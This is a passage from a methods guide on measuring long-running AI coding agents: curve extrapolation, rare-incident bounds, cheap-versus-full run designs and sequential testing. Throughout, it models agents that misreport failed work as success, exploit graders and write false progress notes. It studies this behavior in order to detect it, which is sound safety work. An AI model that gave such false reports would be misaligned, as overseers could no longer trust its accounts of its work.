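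A researcher should test the agent on the real task at least a few times before using a benchmark's task-horizon curve to predict its success rate. If the curve predicts that the agent will complete eight of ten coding runs and it completes two, the curve is wrong for this job.

### From success rates to misconduct

A task horizon, like any pass-or-fail score, doesn't measure whether an agent admits its failures. An agent can even raise its horizon by exploiting the grader, if reviewers miss the exploit.

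The success rate does matter for behavior that follows a failure. By definition, an agent fails half of the tasks at its horizon. If it misreports 5% of its failures, 2.5% of its runs on those tasks end in a false report, whether the horizon is one hour or 64 hours. A better agent fails less often on any given task, but if people respond by giving it longer tasks, the rate of false reports may not fall.

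The choice of curve affects the predicted rate of false reports less than the predicted success rate. On 64-hour tasks, the agent in the earlier table fails 77% of the time under the logistic curve and 94% under the half-life model. If it misreports 5% of its failures, it gives false reports on 3.8% and 4.7% of tasks, respectively. The larger uncertainty is whether the 5% still holds after days of work. If it rose to 15%, the rates would be 12% and 14%. The misreporting rate can't be estimated from a success curve, so the researcher has to measure it in agents that have been working for a long time.

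### What short runs say about long ones

Suppose a researcher watches an agent for 100 hours, in 100 runs of one hour each, and sees no misbehavior. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3% an hour. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one incident in a 24-hour run could then be as high as

1 − (1 − 0.03)^24 = 52%.

A hundred clean hours are therefore compatible with an agent that misbehaves in half of its day-long runs. Four clean runs of 24 hours take about the same agent time and give almost the same upper limit, 53%. This limit also doesn't assume a constant rate of misbehavior, because the runs include the later hours of a day-long task.

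To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of 24-hour runs contain an incident, the researcher needs about 300 runs without one, or 7,200 hours. The researcher could instead use 7,200 one-hour runs, which finish sooner and cost less, but the conclusion would then depend entirely on the assumption that the incident rate stays constant throughout a run.

The table shows the results without that assumption. The risk in the first hour is 3% in every row, and the total risk grows as a power of time, as in the Weibull curve.

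| How the hourly rate changes | Power of time | Risk over 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | 0.5 | 14% |
| Stays constant | 1 | 52% |
| Rises slowly | 1.5 | 97% |
| Rises in proportion to time | 2 | Over 99.9% |

One-hour runs can't distinguish between these rows. The rate could rise because instructions drop out of the context or because failures accumulate. It could seem to fall if only some situations lead to misbehavior. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of misbehaving each hour in 5% of environments and never misbehaves in the others. The average rate in the first hour is 1%, which would extrapolate to 21% over 24 hours. The true figure is 5%, because the extra hours add incidents only in that 5% of environments.

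Extrapolating the causes of a behavior is safer than extrapolating its overall rate. Suppose a researcher wants to predict the rate of false reports in a 24-hour coding job equivalent to three eight-hour jobs in a row. Treating the 2% rate for eight-hour jobs as a risk that recurs in each part gives 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. But the agent writes only one final report. If each part has a 40% chance of leaving a broken test, 78% of the long runs will contain at least one (1 − 0.6³). If 5% of those runs end in a false report, the overall rate is 3.9%. Both calculations use the same data, but the researcher can check the second one in parts. A few 24-hour runs would show whether about three quarters of them contain a broken test, while measuring the rate of false reports would take many more.

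### Forecasting behavior across many more runs

A behavior can also be too rare to appear in a test but common enough to appear in wide use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) studies this problem. Some requests are far more likely than others to make a model misbehave, so the method estimates, for each request, the chance that a single response contains the behavior. This can be possible even when the chance is tiny, because a model assigns a probability to every token it might write, and the probability of a particular harmful text can be calculated from these.

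The method then uses the riskiest request in the sample. Larger samples contain more extreme requests, and the highest chance of harmful behavior rises in a regular way. Suppose it is one in 10⁶ among 1,000 requests and one in 10⁴ among 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the highest chance will be about one in 460 among 100,000 requests (an exponent of 2.7) and one in 60 among a million (an exponent of 1.8). Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict harmful behavior for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

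This method extrapolates to more attempts, not to longer ones. It could help a researcher predict the coding agent's worst case among 100,000 stuck runs from a sample of 1,000, if the researcher could estimate the chance of a false report in each run. That is difficult because an agent can word a false report in countless ways and may act for hours before writing it. The sample would also have to include states from late in a run, because requests from the first hour contain no information about the situations an agent has created for itself by the twentieth.

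### Whether failures become less systematic

If long runs mostly produced random blunders, a safety researcher might worry less about an agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues, in a 2026 paper called *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship program, tried to separate the two. They divide a model's error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

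incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

In one study, models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. This fits the wide spread of results from repeated long runs.

The result doesn't show that systematic misbehavior becomes rarer. If bias² rises from 4 to 6 while variance rises from 4 to 14, incoherence rises from 50% to 70% even though bias², the systematic part of the error, has grown by half.

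For a behavior that either happens or doesn't, incoherence also adds little to knowing how often it happens. If an agent misreports with probability *q* in a given situation, and honesty counts as zero error, bias² is *q*² and variance is *q*(1 − *q*). These add up to *q*, so incoherence, which is variance's share of the total, is 1 − *q*. A stuck agent that misreports 5% of the time has an incoherence of 95%, whether it occasionally misreads the test log or occasionally lies. Distinguishing the two requires testing what the agent knew, such as by asking a separate copy of it about the test result.

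### Checking an extrapolation

- **Hide the longest tasks and predict them.** A researcher with results up to eight hours can fit the curve to tasks of up to two hours and compare its predictions with the rest. A curve that fails over this fourfold extension is unlikely to work over the next one.
- **Fit more than one curve and report the range.** If the logistic and half-life models lead to different decisions, the data can't settle the question and the researcher needs some longer runs.
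- **Extend the curve as little as possible.** For the agent with a 16-hour horizon, the two models predict 35% and 25% at 32 hours, compared with 23% and 6% at 64.
- **Keep the tasks and grading the same when comparing models over time.** Otherwise a change in the suite can look like a change in the rate of progress.
- **For behavior, count incidents by hour in complete runs.** The researcher can then see whether the early hours would have predicted the late ones.

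## Combining cheap measurements with a few full runs

A researcher can use a few full runs to estimate the bias in a cheap measurement, then correct for it across a large set of cheap results. This saves money only when the cheap and full results correlate strongly across tasks. They usually don't for rare behavior such as false reports, so cheap runs are more useful there for choosing which ideas to test with full runs.

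### Correcting the cheap average

Suppose the researcher wants to know how often the coding agent reruns the whole test suite before its final report, across 400 tasks. The agent does a short version of all 400 tasks and the full eight-hour version of 20 chosen at random. It reruns the tests in 55% of all 400 short runs. On the 20 tasks it did both ways, it reruns them in 60% of the short runs and 50% of the full ones. The short version overstates the rate by about 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 55 − 10, or 45%.

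The general formula, for *n* tasks with both kinds of run and *N* tasks with a cheap run, is

estimate = full average on the *n* tasks + *w* × (cheap average on all *N* − cheap average on the *n*).

A weight *w* of 1 gives the 45% above, and a weight of 0 ignores the cheap runs. Any weight chosen in advance gives the right answer on average. The best one is *r* times the ratio of the full results' standard deviation to that of the cheap results, where *r* is the correlation between cheap and full results on the same task. If *s* is the standard deviation of the full results, the variance with the best weight is

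*s*²[(1 − *r*²)/*n* + *r*²/*N*].

Statisticians call the cheap result a control variate, a quantity that varies with the one they want and whose average they know or can estimate cheaply. Engineers who combine crude and detailed simulations call the approach multi-fidelity estimation. The formula above follows from the variance given in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018). *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the approach for cases where a machine-learning model supplies the cheap results, and used a weight of 1. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the adjustable weight.

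The 20 tasks must be a random sample of the 400. If the researcher picks the ones that are easiest to set up, the correction applies only to tasks like those. The researcher must also finish designing the short task before seeing the 20 full results. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that building a predictor from the same data used for the estimate makes the confidence interval too narrow.

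### When the cheap runs are worth their cost

Suppose a full run costs $100 and a cheap one $5, which allows for grading and repeats. Twenty full runs and 400 cheap ones then cost $4,000. If the agent reruns the tests about half the time, *s* is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance is

0.25 × (0.36/20 + 0.64/400) = 0.0049,

which gives a standard error of 7 points. It would take about 51 full runs, costing $5,100, to do as well. With a correlation of 0.5, the same design is worth only about 26 full runs, or $2,600. Spending the whole $4,000 on 40 full runs would be better.

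Part of the problem is that 400 cheap runs are too many. The multi-fidelity survey gives the best ratio of cheap to full runs as

*N*/*n* = √(cost of a full run / cost of a cheap run × *r*²/(1 − *r*²)).

The table shows how many full runs each design is worth.

| Correlation | 20 full and 400 cheap runs | Best way to spend $4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 22 | 40 (full runs only) |
| 0.5 | 26 | 42 (35 full, 100 cheap) |
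| 0.8 | 51 | 66 (31 full, 180 cheap) |
| 0.9 | 87 | 98 (27 full, 260 cheap) |

If a cheap run costs a fraction *c* of a full one, even the best split between cheap and full runs saves money only when *r* is above 2√*c*/(1 + *c*). For a $5 cheap run and a $100 full run, the threshold is 0.43.

### Why the correlation is often low

Chance alone can keep the correlation between short and full runs low, even when the short task is excellent. Suppose the agent is exactly as likely to succeed at the short version of every task as at the full version. A single short run and a single full run of the same task will still often have different outcomes, and their correlation equals the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. With the METR-like figures used earlier, this is 0.67. The 20-and-400 design would then be worth 35 full runs, which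 is less than it costs, though the best split (33 full runs and 133 short ones) would be worth 50.

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) found a similar limit when they combined automatic scores with human ratings of summaries and answers. The human ratings were so noisy that even a perfect automatic score would have reduced the number needed only about threefold. The automatic scores they had reduced it by 7 to 13%.

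When a behavior is rare, nearly all the variation between runs is due to chance. In the earlier example, where false reports occur in 4% of runs on half of all repositories, only 2% of the variance lies between repositories. The correlation between separate cheap and full runs would therefore be about 0.02, making the correction useless. An early warning sign within the same run correlates more strongly. Among stuck runs, false progress notes have a correlation of 0.41 with false reports, but using them would save money only if observing the note cost less than 5% as much as observing the report.

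A high correlation across agents doesn't help either, because the formula uses the correlation across tasks for a single agent, which can be much lower. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the first part of a run whether the agent will succeed, and its ranking of 16 agents had a correlation of 0.991 with the ranking from full runs, but this is a correlation across agents. Chaganty and colleagues' automatic scores ranked whole systems well, but for one system their correlation with human judgments of individual answers was 0.31.

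*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when a researcher compares two versions of the instructions, the relevant correlation is between differences. For each task, the researcher subtracts the result without the extra sentence from the result with it, once for the short runs and once for the full ones. If the sentence helps equally on every task, these differences vary only by chance and their correlation is zero. The formula then gives the short runs no weight, even if they measure the average effect perfectly, because a few full runs aren't enough to confirm that they do.

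### Estimating the correlation from 20 runs

The researcher has to estimate *r* from the same few full runs. With 20 tasks, an estimate of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.92, so the $4,000 design could be as precise as anywhere from 28 to 100 full runs.

An error in *r* also leads to a poor choice of weight. Mani, Xu and colleagues (*No Free Lunch*, 2025) calculated how large the true correlation must be for an estimated weight to do better than ignoring the cheap results, even if those are free. For normally distributed data, the threshold is 1/√(*n* − 2), or 0.24 with 20 full runs. They also found that the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow. In one test with 20 full measurements and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

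Their remedy is cross-fitting. The researcher splits the full runs into two halves, estimates the weight from one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two resulting estimates. This raises the threshold to 0.35 for 20 runs. A simpler option is to fix the weight at 1 in advance. If the cheap and full results have equal variance, this loses little precision at a correlation of 0.8, where the design is still as precise as 47 full runs, but below 0.5 it is less precise than using the full runs alone.

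### A staged study

A researcher with many ideas to test can instead use the shortcut to filter them, and do full runs only for the one that does best. In the coding example, the researcher might have ten new versions of the instructions, all meant to make the agent rerun its tests.

1. **Read five full pilot runs.** They may show, for example, that agents rerun the tests early on but stop doing so after hours of failed repairs.
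2. **Choose a shortcut that keeps the suspected cause.** If the cause is the failed repairs, branching from hour six keeps it and a fresh 20-turn task doesn't. Suppose here that the pilots point to something simpler, such as a slow test suite, which a $5 task can reproduce.
3. **Check the shortcut on 20 new tasks, with both a short and a full run of each.** The check should include at least one changed instruction, because a shortcut can predict rates well and effects badly. Twenty runs are enough to expose only a large mismatch.
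4. **Compare all the versions on the short task.** A hundred runs of each of the ten new versions and the original cost $5,500.
5. **Confirm the best one in fresh full runs.** As in the earlier example, about 30 runs of each version are enough to detect a rise from 60% to 90% in how often agents rerun the tests.

The whole study costs about $14,100, compared with $33,000 for 30 full runs of each of the 11 versions. It still doesn't show that the new instruction reduces false reports, because that would take far more runs.

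The last stage needs new runs because picking the version with the highest score exaggerates that score. With 100 runs per version, the measured rate has a standard error of about 5 points. Even if all ten new versions were equally good, the top one would appear about 8 points better than it is.

Repeated searching can also make a shortcut less accurate. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that searches for better programs in fields where one real evaluation can take 11 to 27 hours. A quick evaluator guides the search, and the system keeps updating it with new real results so that it remains accurate for the unusual programs the search finds. A researcher who writes a second round of instructions based on the first round's winners should repeat the check in step 3 for the same reason.

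### Looking at results between batches

Running the experiment in batches lets the researcher stop once the answer is clear, but each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. Testing at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false positive about 14% of the time. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51% of runs.

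One solution is to decide in advance how many times to check the results and use a stricter significance threshold at each check. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, do this with Pocock's method from clinical trials, which uses the same threshold every time. For an overall error rate of 5%, the *p*-value must fall below 0.029 with two checks or 0.016 with five. A study with five checks needs about 23% more runs than a study with one if it continues to the end. With eight-hour runs, each batch also takes a day or two, so two or three checks are usually enough.

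A betting test allows any number of looks. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes a simple version for comparing a changed agent with the original:

1. Run both on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the result.
2. Start with a score of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 whenever only the changed agent succeeds, and by 0.5 whenever only the original does.
3. Accept the change if the score reaches 20.

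If the change makes no improvement, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the researcher checks it. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, as are ten wins and one loss. For an instruction that raises reruns from 60% to 90%, the test takes about 30 pairs on average.

ZayxShawn compared the betting test with the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score on a small, reused set of problems. When 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models revised their own instructions under that rule, 30 to 42% of the changes they kept brought no improvement on fresh problems. The betting test kept only the one real improvement. These were small models answering short questions, but the statistical problem is the same for agents. The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so a researcher who tests ten changes and wants at most a 5% chance of any false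 positive needs to raise the threshold to 200.

Khosravi and Huo's method can rank all the versions at once and lets the researcher drop weak ones early. It requires a fixed list of versions and a random task order. None of these methods saves much work when the versions perform similarly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that close comparisons can require almost the full set of tasks.

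When a behavior is rare, it is risky to stop testing as soon as the estimate seems precise, because the early runs may have missed the behavior by chance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that guards against this. When the measured rate is below 1%, the tool treats the uncertainty interval as five times wider than it is, so testing continues longer.

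When runs are long, each interim analysis should wait until a whole batch has finished, because the runs that finish first are less likely to contain a stuck agent.

### Plans for the eight-hour coding run

The plans below estimate different quantities, so the cheapest is not necessarily the best value. The times are for running everything in parallel, and don't include building the experiment or reading the results.

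| Plan | Cost | Elapsed time | Quantity estimated | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 full runs | $15,000 | 1 to 2 days | False reports in all runs | Little, but only about three cases to study |
| 150 runs stopped at hour five | $7,950 | 5 hours | Misbehavior in the first five hours | Misses every false report |
| 100 one-hour runs, extrapolated | $820 | 1 hour | Early misbehavior per hour | Assumes that the rate never changes |
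| 20 full runs, then 5 branches from each of 8 snapshots | $3,760 | About a day | False reports by stuck agents | Restored runs may differ from the originals |
| 40 recorded stuck runs, continued by a new model | $1,760 | An afternoon | The new model's false reports after the old model's work | The new model might not reach those situations |
| 60 continuations of 10 written histories | $550 | Half an hour | False reports after those histories | The histories may be unrealistic |
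| 150 short tasks | $750 | Half an hour | False reports in the short task | Leaves out hours of earlier work |
| 20 full runs and 400 cheap ones | $4,000 | About a day | How often agents rerun their tests | Little if the 20 tasks are random, but the interval may be too narrow |

The branching plan is the best compromise for estimating the overall rate of false reports, because its 20 full runs also show how often agents get stuck. The short task is better for screening many instructions because it takes much less compute, provided it has passed a check against full runs.

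### What to report

Readers can't judge a result from shortened runs unless they know how the researcher shortened them. A report should include:

- The limits on turns, tokens, cost and time, whether the agent knew about them, and how many runs reached each limit in each version of the experiment.
- Why each run ended, such as a final answer, a limit, a crash or the researcher's decision. If the researcher checked results between batches, the report should also give the number of looks and the rule for stopping.
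- How many runs the researcher restarted, and why. Suppose crashes end 20% of stuck runs and 5% of the others, and the researcher replaces each crashed run with a new one. The share of stuck runs in the final data falls from 40% to 36%, and the measured rate of false reports falls from 2% to 1.8%.
- The rule for choosing snapshots, when the researcher wrote it, and the number of snapshots as well as the number of branches.
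- Who or what wrote each history (the tested model, another model or a person), what the researcher changed, and how often the tested model reaches that situation by itself.
- For a combined estimate, the number of full and cheap runs, how the researcher chose the tasks for the full runs, the correlation with its confidence interval, and the weight. The average from the full runs alone should appear beside the corrected one, so that readers can see how much the cheap runs changed the answer.
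- Every version of the instructions and every shortcut that the researcher tried, including those that failed.
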